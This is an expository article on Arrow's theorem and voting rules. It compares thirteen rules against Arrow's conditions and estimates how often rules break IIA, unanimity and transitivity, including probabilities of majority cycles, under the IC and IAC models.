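- Anti-plurality ranks alternatives by how few voters put them last. B has no last places, C has four and A has five, so the order is BCA.
- Dowdall gives 1 point for a first place, 1/2 for a second, 1/3 for a third and so on. B gets 6 points, A about 5.7 and C about 4.8, so the order is BAC.
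- Top-two runoff keeps the two alternatives with the most first places and holds a majority vote between them. A and B go through and B wins by five to four, so the order is BAC.
- Instant-runoff voting (IRV, also called the Hare rule) repeatedly drops the alternative with the fewest first places and transfers those ballots to their next choice. C goes out first, and its two ballots give B a lead of five to four over A. The order is BAC.
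- Coombs works like IRV but drops the alternative with the most last places. A goes out first and then C, so the order is BCA.
- Baldwin repeatedly drops the alternative with the lowest Borda score and recalculates the scores. C goes out first with 7 points and B then beats A, so the order is BAC.
- Nanson drops every alternative whose Borda score is at or below the average, then recalculates. The average here is 9 points, so A with 8 and C with 7 go out together and tie behind B.
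- Copeland gives an alternative one point for each rival it beats in a head-to-head majority vote and half a point for each tie. B beats both rivals and C beats A, so the order is BCA.
- Minimax ranks alternatives by the size of their worst head-to-head defeat, smallest first. B has no defeats, A loses by one vote at worst, and C loses to B by five, so the order is BAC.
- Ranked pairs goes through the head-to-head results from the largest margin to the smallest, and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. All three results are compatible here, and the order is BCA.

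Only plurality, of the thirteen rules, puts A first. The other twelve put B first but differ on second place: six rank A second, five rank C second, and Nanson ties A and C. These differences matter because Arrow's conditions apply to the whole ordering.

Only some of these rules have been used in large public elections. France elects its president by a top-two runoff, and Australia elects its House of Representatives by IRV (Felsenthal 2010, *Review of Paradoxes Afflicting Various Voting Procedures*). Real IRV counts can stop once one candidate tops a majority of ballots, because officials need only a winner. Pandit and Cutrone need a full ordering, so they eliminate every alternative and rank them in reverse order of elimination.

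Under Coombs, this choice can change the winner. Suppose three voters rank ABC, two rank ACB and four rank BCA. The definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* includes the majority stop, so A wins at once because five of the nine voters put A first. Without the stop, A goes out first because it has the most last places, four.

### The thirteen rules and four conditions

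In this table, "yes" means a rule meets the condition in every possible profile, and "no" means it violates the condition in at least one. The entries come from Pandit and Cutrone. The table leaves out unrestricted domain because all thirteen rules accept any profile of strict rankings.

| Rule | Transitivity | Unanimity | IIA | Non-dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | yes | no | no | yes |
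| Anti-plurality | yes | no | no | yes |
| Top-two runoff | yes | no | no | yes |
| IRV | yes | no | no | yes |
| Nanson | yes | no | no | yes |
| Minimax | yes | no | no | yes |
| Borda | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Dowdall | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Coombs | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Baldwin | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Copeland | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Ranked pairs | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Pairwise majority | no | yes | yes | yes |

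Arrow's theorem proves half of the failures in the IIA column. Borda, Dowdall, Coombs, Baldwin, Copeland and ranked pairs meet all the other conditions, so they must break IIA. The other six rules break unanimity, so the theorem does not show whether they also break IIA. A rule that always returns the same ranking, for example, breaks unanimity but satisfies IIA. Each of the six therefore needs its own counterexample.

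### How the rules break IIA

Under the Borda count, voters can widen the points gap between A and B by ranking C between them. Suppose three voters rank ABC and two rank BCA. A gets 3 × 2 = 6 points and B gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7, so B leads. If the two BCA voters switch to BAC, A gains a point from each of them and leads by 8 to 7. The leader changes only because two voters moved C, since three voters prefer A to B and two prefer B to A in both profiles.

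The same example shows how to manipulate a Borda election. If the two voters sincerely rank the candidates BAC, they can make B win by pretending to like A least. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Borda is said to have replied to this objection that his scheme was intended for honest people. Two much earlier advocates of the method, Ramon Lull and Nicholas of Cusa, recommended that voters first swear to tell the truth.

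IRV breaks IIA because a third candidate can change who is eliminated first. Suppose four voters rank ABC, two rank BAC and three rank CBA. B has the fewest first places, with two, and is eliminated. B's ballots pass to A, who beats C six to three. If C had not stood, the three CBA ballots would have counted for B, who would have beaten A five to four.

This becomes a violation of IIA in Arrow's sense if C stays in the election but moves to the bottom of every ballot. That gives four ABC ballots and five BAC ballots, and IRV ranks B above A. It ranked A above B before, although no voter has changed how they rank A relative to B.

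C is a strong candidate in this example, with more first-place votes than B. In a three-candidate IRV election, only the runner-up can be a spoiler. If the candidate eliminated first had withdrawn, the winner would be the same, because the other two would still face each other in the last round. IRV therefore removes the effect of a weak third candidate, which can decide a plurality election, but not the effect of a strong one.

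Felsenthal gives an example in which the spoiler, C, ties for the most first-place votes. Of 17 voters, six put B first, six put C first and five put A first. A is eliminated, and B beats C by nine to eight. But if C withdraws before the count, A beats B by nine to eight.

IRV can also break IIA when no candidate is a spoiler. The textbook chapter *Trouble in Democracy* imagines fifteen judges ranking three contestants, Pam, Katie and Rachel:

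| Judges | First contest | Rematch |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Pam, Rachel, Katie | Rachel, Pam, Katie |
| 3 | Katie, Pam, Rachel | Katie, Pam, Rachel |
| 3 | Rachel, Pam, Katie | Rachel, Pam, Katie |
| 3 | Katie, Rachel, Pam | Katie, Rachel, Pam |

In the first contest, Rachel is eliminated with three first places, and Pam then beats Katie by nine to six. In the rematch, six judges move Rachel above Pam. This leaves Pam with no first places, so she is eliminated first and finishes below Katie, although nine of the fifteen judges prefer Pam to Katie in both contests. In either contest, the winner would stay the same if one of the losers withdrew.

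Copeland's rule breaks independence of irrelevant alternatives even though it uses only head-to-head results, because it ranks A against B by counting their victories over all alternatives, including C. Suppose two voters rank the alternatives ABC and one ranks them BCA. A beats both rivals and B beats C, so the scores are 2, 1 and 0, and the order is ABC. If one ABC voter switches to CAB, A still beats B and B still beats C, but C now beats A. Each alternative then has one victory, so all three tie. A was ranked above B and now ties with it, although no voter has changed their preference between A and B.

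Ranked pairs also starts from head-to-head results, but it must discard one of them when they form a cycle. Suppose three voters rank ABC, two rank CAB and four rank BCA. B beats C by seven to two, C beats A by six to three, and A beats B by five to four. Ranked pairs accepts the two larger victories and discards A's victory over B, so the order is BCA. If every voter moves C to the bottom, A still beats B by five to four, but there is no longer a cycle, so that victory stands and the order is ABC.

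### Why some rules break unanimity

Plurality and IRV both break unanimity, even though it is a weak condition. If every voter ranks ABC, plurality ties B and C because neither gets any first-place votes. But every voter prefers B to C, so unanimity requires the social ordering to put B strictly above C.

The five other rules that break unanimity also produce a tie from these ballots:

- Under IRV, B and C share the lowest number of first places, zero. Pandit and Cutrone eliminate all tied alternatives together, so B and C finish level.
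- Under top-two runoff, A goes through and B and C tie for the other place. Pandit and Cutrone settle such ties by lot, so C may take the place and finish ahead of B.
- Under minimax, B loses to A by the whole electorate, and C loses to both A and B by the same margin. Only the worst defeat counts, so B and C tie.
- Under Nanson, *n* voters give A, B and C Borda scores of 2*n*, *n* and 0. The average is *n*, so B is exactly average and goes out with C.
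- Under anti-plurality, the tie is at the top, because neither A nor B has any last places.

Except under anti-plurality, A is still the sole winner, and the failure affects only the order below A. Felsenthal found that plurality, top-two runoff, IRV, minimax and Nanson cannot elect a candidate when every voter prefers the same rival. The lower order can still matter, because if A turns down the post, B and C are tied as replacements even though every voter prefers B.

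Anti-plurality breaks the Pareto condition because it can elect a candidate whom every voter ranks below another. Felsenthal describes three voters who rank four candidates ABCD, CABD and DABC. Each approves their top three, which is equivalent to casting an anti-plurality ballot against the last. A and B tie for first with three approvals each, so a random draw would elect B half the time, although all three voters prefer A to B.

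These unanimity failures can occur only when every voter prefers the same alternative in a pair, so they become rare as the electorate grows. Plurality fails only if the preferred alternative also has no first-place votes. With Pandit and Cutrone's treatment of ties, IRV breaks unanimity in exactly the same profiles as plurality. If everyone prefers B to C, then C has no first-place votes and is always eliminated in the first round. B is eliminated with it only if B has no first-place votes either.

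Suppose every voter prefers B to C. The rules that satisfy unanimity rank B above C for different reasons. Under Borda and Dowdall, each place on a ballot earns more points than the one below it, so B outscores C on every ballot. Under Baldwin, B always has a higher Borda score than C, so it cannot be eliminated before C or in the same round. Under Coombs, B has no last places while C remains, so it cannot be eliminated first. Under Copeland, B beats C and does at least as well as C against every other candidate D, because any voter who prefers C to D also prefers B to D. Ranked pairs starts with the unanimous victories and keeps them all, because unanimous preferences cannot form a cycle.

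The treatment of ties and averages accounts for much of the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines Nanson's method as dropping only alternatives strictly below the average. This version satisfies unanimity with three alternatives but not with four. If every voter ranks ABCD, C and D are both below the average and are eliminated together, even though every voter prefers C to D.

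All six rules would satisfy unanimity if they used Borda scores to break ties between alternatives, including ties for a runoff place. If everyone prefers B to C, B always has the higher Borda score. The rules would still have to violate IIA, because they would then meet all of Arrow's other conditions.

The same ties also prove that the six unrepaired rules break IIA. Suppose every voter moves A from the top to the bottom, changing all the ballots from ABC to BCA. Under plurality, IRV, top-two runoff, minimax and Nanson, B is now the sole winner and therefore strictly above C. In the ABC election, B was level with C or, under top-two runoff, could fall below it by lot. Yet every voter prefers B to C in both elections. Under anti-plurality, A is level with B when all the ballots are ABC and strictly above it when they are all ACB, although every voter prefers A to B in both cases.

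### Why only pairwise majority keeps IIA

Pairwise majority satisfies IIA because it decides each pair separately and never combines the results. The other twelve rules use information from outside the pair, such as places on the ballot, the order of elimination or results against other candidates.

A rule that satisfies IIA and uses only voters' preferences must decide between A and B as if they were the only two options. With an odd number of voters and no tied rankings, majority rule is the only method that meets May's fairness conditions for a two-way vote. Any rule that meets both IIA and those conditions must therefore be pairwise majority, which can produce cycles.

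When a cycle leaves no first choice, an election official with only the pairwise results would need another rule to name a winner.

Even without a cycle, ties can prevent the results from forming an ordering when the number of voters is even. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with two voters, one ranking CAB and the other BCA. They disagree on A versus B and on B versus C, so both pairs tie. In an ordering, A and C would then have to tie too, but both voters prefer C to A.

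In 1958 the economist Duncan Black proposed keeping majority voting and adding a second rule for cycles. His method elects the Condorcet winner, the alternative that beats every other one head to head, and uses the Borda count if there isn't one. *Trouble in Democracy* tests it on fifteen ballots: seven ABC, six BCA and two CAB. A beats B by nine to six, B beats C by thirteen to two, and C beats A by eight to seven. The Borda scores are 16 for A, 19 for B and 10 for C, so B wins. Without C there is no cycle, and A wins. Black's method always gives a result, but its choice between A and B can depend on whether C is an option, which pairwise majority avoids.

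Copeland and ranked pairs also break IIA. With an odd number of voters and strict ballots, both rules return the pairwise majority order whenever there is no cycle, so any two profiles that together show a violation must include at least one with a cycle.

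## How can a failure rate be defined and measured?

*Vote of no confidence* (McKenna, 2008), an article on electoral reform, quotes a remark Arrow made late in life about the limits of his theorem: "All I proved is that all can work badly at times." The article adds that many reformers would rather adopt the system that works most of the time than hold out for a perfect one.

The theorem does not identify that system, because a single bad profile is enough for a rule to fail a condition. Nine voters who rank three alternatives without ties can produce 6⁹ profiles, about ten million. In general, *n* voters and *k* alternatives give (*k*!)ⁿ profiles. If all of them were equally likely, a rule that failed on only one would have a failure probability of (*k*!)⁻ⁿ. *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem* (2009) raises the objection that failures this rare would make the theorem irrelevant in practice. Its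 main result answers the objection with a lower bound on failure rates for rules that satisfy IIA and are not close to a dictatorship.

### Conditions that one profile can settle

A failure rate is a share of elections, so we need a way to decide which elections count as failures. Standard rules always satisfy two of Arrow's conditions, unrestricted domain and non-dictatorship, because they accept every profile of strict rankings and treat voters alike. Pandit and Cutrone therefore measure only transitivity, unanimity and IIA.

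We can check transitivity with a single profile by applying the rule and seeing whether the result is an ordering. Unanimity is almost as simple to check. We look for a pair of alternatives that all voters rank the same way, and see whether the rule ranks them that way too.

Pairs of candidates that all voters rank the same way become rarer as the electorate grows. If each voter is equally likely to prefer A or B, three voters all agree on that pair in one election out of 4 on average, and ten voters in one out of 512. A low unanimity failure rate in a large electorate is therefore little evidence of how the rule ranks unanimous pairs.

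In *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*, Sana, Wells and colleagues (2025) replace this yes-or-no test with a score. For each pair of alternatives, they find the share of voters who agree with the social ranking, then take the lowest share, M. The score is M/(1 − M) if M is below one half, and 1 otherwise. It is 0 when the rule overrides a unanimous preference, and 1 only when the rule follows every majority preference. The Borda count always satisfies unanimity but can score below 1, so the score measures agreement with majorities as well as Arrow's unanimity condition.

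### Three measures of IIA failure

IIA compares two profiles, so no election can violate it alone. Researchers have measured its failures in three ways.

 

An existence test counts an election as a failure if some other profile, with the same preferences between A and B, gives a different result for A and B. Pandit and Cutrone use a version of this test. For each pair of alternatives, they record how the rule ranks the pair and count the voters on each side. They then generate 500 random profiles with the same number of voters on each side. If the rule ranks the pair differently in any of these, the election counts as a violation. Three alternatives form three pairs and six form fifteen, so adding alternatives gives an election more chances to fail.

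In a removal test for spoilers, researchers delete each losing candidate in turn and recount the ballots. The election counts as a failure if any deletion changes the winner.

The two tests can disagree about the same election, as the earlier five-voter Borda example shows:

| | Election 1 | Election 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings | 3 ABC, 2 BCA | 3 ABC, 2 BAC |
| Points for A, B, C | 6, 7, 2 | 8, 7, 0 |
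| Winner | B | A |
| Winner if C withdraws | A | A |
| Winner if the other loser withdraws | B | A |
| Removal test | fails | passes |
| Existence test | fails | fails |

Three voters prefer A to B in both elections, yet Borda puts A and B in a different order in each, so both elections fail the existence test. Only election 1, where C is a spoiler, fails the removal test. In election 2 no candidate's withdrawal changes the outcome, so a voter who looked at that election alone would have no reason to complain.

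If a candidate whom everyone ranks last has no effect on how a rule orders the others, the existence test finds at least as many failures of that rule as the removal test does. This is because moving a spoiler to the bottom of every ballot gives the second profile that the existence test needs. The existence test also covers the whole ordering rather than only first place, as the removal test does.

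With three alternatives, Borda passes the existence test in an election exactly when every pair has a majority of more than two-thirds. A voter who prefers A to B gives A a lead of two points if C comes between them and one point otherwise. A is therefore certain to finish ahead of B, however voters rank C, only if A's supporters outnumber B's by more than two to one.

The third measure, the two-draw rate, uses a definition by the computer scientist Noam Nisan that Mossel presents. It is the probability that the rule ranks A and B differently in two randomly drawn profiles, where each voter's preference between A and B is the same in both. This measures how often a change in voters' other preferences changes the rule's ranking of A and B, rather than whether it ever could.

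Suppose again that three voters prefer A to B and two prefer B to A. Each voter can put C in any of three places, which gives 3⁵ = 243 profiles. Under Borda, A scores higher than B in 191 of them, ties with B in 44 and scores lower in 8. All 243 profiles fail the existence test, but two drawn at random give different results 35% of the time.

If each voter is equally likely to have any of the six rankings, five voters split three to two over A and B in 62.5% of elections. Wider splits always give the same Borda result between A and B, wherever voters place C. The failure rate for this pair is therefore 62.5% under the existence test, and the two-draw rate is 22%.

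Sana and colleagues also turn the removal test into a score. They delete each candidate in turn, including the winner, and recount the votes. They then count the swaps of neighbouring candidates needed to turn the new order into the original order without the deleted candidate. They average these counts, divide the average by the largest possible count and subtract the result from 1. A score of 1 means that no removal reorders the remaining candidates. Election 1 scores 2/3 because only removing C reverses the remaining pair, and election 2 scores 1.

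They treat a score of 1 on every profile as equivalent to IIA. It does imply IIA, but the converse needs a further assumption about how the rule behaves when the list of candidates changes. For example, a rule that copies one voter's ranking when three candidates stand and a different voter's when two stand satisfies IIA on each list but can still score below 1.

### Two models of a random electorate

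Even with a test, the failure rate depends on how likely each profile is. The two most common models of these probabilities are Impartial Culture (IC) and Impartial Anonymous Culture (IAC).

Under IC, each voter independently draws a ranking, and every ranking has the same probability. Three voters and three alternatives give 6³ = 216 equally likely profiles. Under IAC, every possible set of counts of how many voters have each ranking is equally likely, regardless of who cast which ballot. Three voters can produce 56 such sets.

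The difference matters because some counts correspond to more profiles than others. With three voters, a count of three identical ballots corresponds to one profile, while a count of three different ballots corresponds to six.

| Ballots | Counts | Profiles | Probability under IC | Probability under IAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 6 | 6 | 2.8% | 10.7% |
| Two the same | 30 | 90 | 41.7% | 53.6% |
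| All different | 20 | 120 | 55.6% | 35.7% |

With three voters, Borda passes the existence test only if all the ballots are the same. Its failure rate on the same test is therefore 97.2% under IC but 89.3% under IAC.

*The Value of Research Based on Simple Assumptions about Voters' Preferences* (Gehrlein and Lepelley, 2010) describes an urn that links IC and IAC. The urn starts with six balls, one for each ranking of three candidates. If each voter in turn draws a ball, adopts its ranking and puts it back, the result is IC. If each voter also adds another ball with the same ranking, the result is IAC. After the first voter draws ABC, the second draws ABC with probability 1/6 under IC and 2/7 under IAC, so voters' rankings tend to be more alike under IAC.

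IAC can also be described using independent voters. First, the six probabilities are chosen at random, with every combination that adds up to 1 equally likely. Each voter then independently draws a ranking using those probabilities. Averaging over all the combinations gives the same results as IAC.

The two models diverge further as the electorate grows. Under IC, each voter is as likely to prefer A to B as B to A, so the split approaches 50–50. With 10,000 voters, the share who prefer A lies between 49% and 51% in about 95% of elections. Under IAC, the random probabilities usually give one side an advantage, which a larger electorate does not cancel. The share who prefer A lies between 49% and 51% in fewer than 4% of large elections, and more than two-thirds of voters prefer the same side in about 42%.

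Under IC, therefore, almost every large election is nearly tied between every pair of candidates, and a small change elsewhere on the ballots can reverse the result. Borda passes the existence test only if majorities exceed two-thirds, so in a large electorate it almost never passes under IC but sometimes does under IAC.

### Estimating a rate from random draws

For three voters, a computer can check all 216 profiles. With ten voters there are about 60 million, and the number grows faster when there are more candidates. Researchers therefore use Monte Carlo estimation, in which they draw profiles at random from a model, apply the test to each and report the share that fail.

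If the true failure rate is *p*, the standard error of an estimate from N independent draws is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/N. Pandit and Cutrone draw 10,000 profiles for each setting. At a true rate of 6.25%, which is the limiting rate of majority cycles among three candidates under IAC, the standard error is about 0.24 percentage points, and about 95% of estimates fall within half a percentage point of the true rate. Halving the standard error takes four times as many draws.

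Their Borda results provide a check on this. Borda can violate only IIA, so its IIA violation rate equals its joint violation rate. For three voters and three alternatives under IAC, their two estimates are 89.08% and 89.38%. The exact rate is 50/56, or 89.29%, and both estimates are within one standard error of it.

Apart from sampling error, the published rates are lower bounds, because the search through 500 alternative profiles can miss a violation if few of the possible profiles would reveal it. If 1% of them would, the search misses the violation less than 1% of the time, but if only 0.1% would, it misses it about 61% of the time. Increasing the number of draws does not correct this. Checking every possible profile would, but with 30 voters and three alternatives there are 3³⁰ profiles for each pair, about 200 trillion.

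Very rare failures can also be missing from the original draws, so a reported rate of 0.00% does not prove that a rule meets the condition. If none of 10,000 elections fails, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.03% at the usual 95% confidence level.

### The dispute over IC and IAC

Hardly anyone thinks real voters' rankings follow IC or IAC. Sana and colleagues call such uniform models highly unrealistic and cite a review by Nicolaus Tideman and Florenz Plassmann, who wrote that nobody had adopted these models believing they might describe actual elections. Real voters respond to parties, issues and one another, so some rankings are far more common than others. Pandit and Cutrone warn that skewed preferences could give different failure rates.

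Gehrlein and Lepelley call it "extraordinarily unsurprising" that real elections do not fit the IC and IAC models, but defend the models as benchmarks. Neither model gives any candidate a general advantage, which makes close contests and majority cycles more likely. A paradox that is rare under these conditions should be even rarer in practice. Their main example is the majority cycle, whose rate with three candidates approaches about 9% under IC and 6% under IAC as the number of voters grows.

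They also point to the shortage of data. An election normally uses one voting rule, and its results seldom show who would have won under another. Researchers who reconstruct full rankings from partial records must make assumptions. When Michel Regenwetter and colleagues studied four data sets, small changes in those assumptions produced very different majority rankings. A simple model at least gives exact, reproducible results and lets a researcher change one feature at a time.

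This defence has limits, because some electorates have a higher cycle rate than IC. If each voter's ranking is ABC, BCA or CAB, each with probability one third, a large electorate almost always produces a cycle. Gehrlein and Lepelley exclude such cases by restricting their claim to electorates without a built-in bias towards a cycle or a Condorcet winner.

A low failure rate under a model that exaggerates failures is reassuring, but a high rate may come from the exaggeration. Borda is almost certain to fail the existence test under IC because of the near ties, so this result gives little indication of how often it would fail in an electorate with clear majorities. Gehrlein and Lepelley recommend checking whether differences between rules persist under several models.

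### Spatial models and survey data

Spatial models derive rankings from political positions. Each voter and candidate has a position on a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional space, and voters rank the candidates from nearest to farthest. If A, B and C stand in that order on a line, no voter ranks B last, so only ABC, BAC, BCA and CBA can occur. When positions lie on a line, the number of voters is odd and there are no ties in distance, the candidate closest to the median voter beats every rival head to head.

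Calia and Sivek, in *Disagreement of Counting Methods in Simulated Ranked Preference Elections*, place voters in a two- or three-dimensional space and let them leave distant candidates unranked. With four or six candidates, 95% to 99.9% of their simulated elections have a Condorcet winner, compared with about 60% in separate simulations with uniformly random ballots. They also test a mixed model in which voters care about direction as well as distance, and may prefer a more extreme candidate on their own side. In one version of this model, where each voter has only a 20% chance of ranking every candidate, 88% of elections have a Condorcet winner.

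Other researchers fit the positions to survey answers. In *Candidate Moderation Under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*, McCune, Jones and colleagues (2026) use the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of more than 50,000 Americans. They re-examine a finding by Atkinson, Foley and Ganz that Condorcet methods, which elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, choose much more moderate candidates than IRV. They measure the winner's distance from the median voter, which is not one of Arrow's conditions, but their experiment tests how much a comparison of voting rules depends on the assumptions made about voters.

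They place 100,001 voters per state on a line from very liberal to very conservative, and pick three or four of them at random as candidates. For each setting, they simulate 100,000 elections under six models of behaviour:

- In the ideal model, everyone votes, knows the candidates' exact positions and ranks them all.
- With ideological truncation, voters leave distant candidates unranked.
- With random truncation, some voters submit short ballots regardless of the candidates' positions.
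- With abstention, voters stay at home if no candidate is close to them.
- With noise, voters misjudge the candidates' positions.
- The combined model includes ideological truncation, abstention and noise.

Under the ideal model, the IRV winner is usually farther from the median than the Condorcet winner. In Alaska, with four candidates and a polarised electorate, the average distance is 0.132 for IRV and 0.097 for the Condorcet method, on a line of length 1. Under ideological truncation and the combined model, most of this difference disappears across the states, and in some settings the IRV winner is slightly closer to the median. Short ballots account for most of the change, and noise accounts for the least.

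A small example shows how short ballots can have this effect. Suppose B stands between A and C, and 100 voters submit 41 ABC, 10 BAC, 9 BCA and 40 CBA ballots. B beats A by 59 to 41 and C by 60 to 40, so B is the Condorcet winner. IRV eliminates B, who has only 19 first places, and elects A. Now suppose 19 of the CBA voters list only C. They no longer support B against A, so A beats B by 41 to 40. A also beats C by 51 to 49, so A is now the Condorcet winner, and IRV still elects A.

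The size of the effect depends on how the model represents short ballots. McCune and colleagues set their truncation rules so that about a third of voters rank only one candidate, as in competitive American ranked-choice elections, but they do not know whether distance or chance better explains why voters stop ranking. They also chose the amount of noise without data to support it. The effect also varies by state. In four-candidate elections with polarised voters, the combined model reduces the gap between IRV and the Condorcet method by about three-quarters in Michigan but only about a third in Alaska.

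## How often does pairwise majority voting produce a cycle?

Pairwise majority voting can violate only one of the three measured conditions, transitivity, and we can check each profile for a violation on its own. For small electorates, we can therefore count the violations exactly instead of estimating them.

### Three voters, counted by hand

Suppose three voters rank three alternatives without ties. A cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A needs at least two votes for each result, or six in all. No voter can supply more than two, because anyone who ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C. So each voter must supply exactly two, which only the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB do. Each ranking must appear once, since otherwise one result would get fewer than two votes.

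Three voters can divide these rankings among themselves in six ways. The opposite cycle, which comes from ACB, CBA and BAC, adds six more. So 12 of the 216 profiles produce a cycle, and the rate under IC is 5.56%. Under IAC, the 12 profiles form two of the 56 possible sets of ballots, so the rate is 3.57%. Pandit and Cutrone got 5.54% and 3.57% in their simulations.

Under both models, one in ten elections with three different ballots produces a cycle. The overall cycle rate is higher under IC than under IAC because three different ballots are more common under IC.

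### The limit for large electorates

With an odd number of voters, the IC rate rises slowly as the electorate grows. It is 6.9% for five voters, 7.8% for nine and 8.2% for fifteen, according to figures collected in Harrison-Trainor's *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (2020).

In a large electorate, each of the two possible cycles among three alternatives has a probability of about 4.4%, and each of the six orders about 15.2%. The three two-way contests have eight possible combinations of results, two of which are cycles, so the probability of a cycle would be 25% if the contests were independent. It is lower because two of the three rankings that put A above B also put A above C, so an alternative that wins one contest is more likely to win the other.

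Mossel derives the limit using the same signs as in the short proof of Arrow's theorem. For each voter, *x* is + if the voter prefers A to B, *y* is + if they prefer B to C, and *z* is + if they prefer C to A. The majority signs of *x*, *y* and *z* across an odd number of voters are *u*, *v* and *w*. A cycle occurs when *u*, *v* and *w* are all equal.

1. The expression (1 + *uv* + *vw* + *wu*)/4 equals 1 if the three signs are equal. Otherwise one product is 1 and the other two are −1, so the expression equals 0. Its average is therefore the probability of a cycle.
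2. Under IC the three products have the same average, E, so the probability is (1 + 3E)/4.
3. For a single voter, x and y agree in two of the six rankings, ABC and CBA, and differ in the other four. The average of their product is (2 − 4)/6 = −1/3.
4. As the electorate grows, the central limit theorem makes the margins of A over B and of B over C behave like two normal variables with correlation −1/3. Such variables have opposite signs with probability arccos(−1/3)/π, or about 60.8%, and the same sign with probability 39.2%. So E approaches 0.392 − 0.608 = −0.216.
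5. Substituting this into (1 + 3E)/4 gives 1 − 3 arccos(−1/3)/(2π), or about 8.8%.

The arccosine in step 4 is the angle between two arrows drawn from one point so that the cosine of the angle equals the correlation. Here the angle is about 109.5 degrees. For a line through that point in a random direction, the two variables have opposite signs when the line separates the arrows, which happens with probability 109.5/180. Mossel traces the result to a 1952 article by the French mathematician Georges-Théodule Guilbaud.

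For IAC, Diss and Pérez-Asurmendi, in *Consistent collective decisions under majorities based on difference of votes*, express a cycle as a set of inequalities on the number of voters with each ranking, and count the whole-number solutions. For an odd number of voters *n*, their result simplifies to

(1/16) × (*n* − 1)(*n* + 7) / ((*n* + 2)(*n* + 4)).

This gives 3.57% for three voters and 4.76% for five. As *n* grows, the fraction on the right approaches 1, so the rate approaches 1/16, or 6.25%. William Gehrlein and Peter Fishburn found this limit in 1976.

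The two limits are close but describe different kinds of cycle. Under IC, cycles come from chance differences between nearly tied alternatives, and a new sample of voters would usually not repeat them. Under IAC, about one in sixteen of the possible mixtures of rankings produces a majority cycle, and almost any large sample of voters from such a mixture would have the same cycle.

The IC limit also depends on exact balance between the alternatives. Caizergues, Durand and colleagues (2025) study the Mallows model in *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates*. In this model, a ranking becomes less likely with each swap of neighbours that separates it from a reference ranking. If each swap halves the probability and there are three alternatives, a voter prefers the first alternative in the reference ranking to the second with probability two-thirds. With 101 voters, the paper's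 formula implies that the first alternative fails to be the Condorcet winner in about three elections in 10,000, and this failure rate falls exponentially as the number of voters grows.

### How tied pairs break transitivity

With three alternatives, four voters cannot produce a cycle. Each of the cycle's three pairwise results would need at least three votes, or nine in total, and four voters can supply only eight, two each. Pandit and Cutrone nevertheless report that the IC rate rises from 5.5% with three voters to 30.7% with four.

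All the failures with four voters come from ties. Suppose two voters rank ABC, one ranks BCA and one ranks CAB. A beats B and B beats C, each by three votes to one, so an ordering would have to put A above C, but A and C tie at two votes each. The other failures have two tied pairs and one strict preference, as in the earlier two-voter example.

Some ties still produce an ordering, such as when A and B tie and both beat C. In a full count of the 1,296 profiles, 396 (30.56%) fail to produce an ordering.

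How much ties matter depends on how strictly we read transitivity. Diss and Pérez-Asurmendi calculate IAC rates for three versions of the requirement:

| Voters | Strict cycle | Strict preference not transitive | Not an ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.57% | 3.57% | 3.57% |
| 4 | 0% | 4.76% | 23.81% |
| 5 | 4.76% | 4.76% | 4.76% |
| 10 | 1.40% | 8.39% | 15.38% |
| 100 | 5.38% | 7.07% | 7.20% |
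| 1,000 | 6.16% | 6.34% | 6.34% |
| 100,000 | 6.25% | 6.25% | 6.25% |

The last column shows how often majority rule fails Arrow's condition. With ten voters, it fails eleven times as often as it produces a strict cycle. With 100,000 voters, ties are so rare that the three rates agree to two decimal places.

In the electorates with an even number of voters that Pandit and Cutrone tested, transitivity violations become less frequent as the number of voters increases. Under IC, their rate for three alternatives falls from 30.7% with four voters to 23.8% with ten, 13.1% with 100 and 9.2% with 10,000. With an odd number of voters, the rate rises towards the same limit from below as the electorate grows. Pandit and Cutrone conclude that violations decrease as the number of voters increases, but the only odd electorate in their simulations has three voters.

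The effect of ties fades slowly as the number of voters grows. Between 100 and 10,000 voters, the excess over the 8.8% limit falls from 4.3 percentage points to 0.4, or to about a tenth. This matches Caizergues and colleagues' proof about Condorcet winners under IC. When the number of voters is even, the main correction to the limiting probability is inversely proportional to the square root of that number. The correction is zero for odd numbers of voters, so the probability is close to the limit even in small electorates.

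A rule can also create ties by design if it requires a minimum lead to rank one alternative above another. Diss and Pérez-Asurmendi examine such rules for large electorates under IAC. If the lead must exceed 10% of the electorate, strict cycles fall from 6.25% of elections to about 1%. At a third of the electorate, which means a two-thirds majority, they become impossible, because each voter can support at most two of a cycle's three results. But any smaller lead counts as a tie, and these ties can also break transitivity. The share of results that are not orderings, and so violate Arrow's condition, rises to 19% with a required lead of 10% and to 37% with a required lead of one third.

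### More alternatives

Pandit and Cutrone's rates rise steeply as the number of alternatives grows. The table compares their results for 10,000 voters with Harrison-Trainor's limiting probability that no Condorcet winner exists under IC.

| Alternatives | Not an ordering, IC | Not an ordering, IAC | No Condorcet winner, IC limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.2% | 6.3% | 8.8% |
| 4 | 27.4% | 24.1% | 17.5% |
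| 5 | 48.9% | 46.7% | 25.1% |
| 6 | 68.6% | 67.1% | 31.5% |

Majority voting produces a complete ordering only if no set of three alternatives forms a cycle. Four alternatives contain four such sets, five contain ten and six contain twenty. Under IC, each set has the same 8.8% chance of a cycle in a large electorate, so six alternatives produce an average of 1.75 three-way cycles per election. These cycles often occur together, so almost a third of elections have none.

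The gap between IC and IAC narrows as alternatives are added because IAC assigns random probabilities to complete rankings. Only one ranking puts A, B and C in a given order when there are three alternatives, but 120 of the 720 rankings do when there are six, and their random probabilities largely average out. This makes the contests among any three alternatives almost as close as under IC, so the cycle rates become similar.

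### Cycles among the losers

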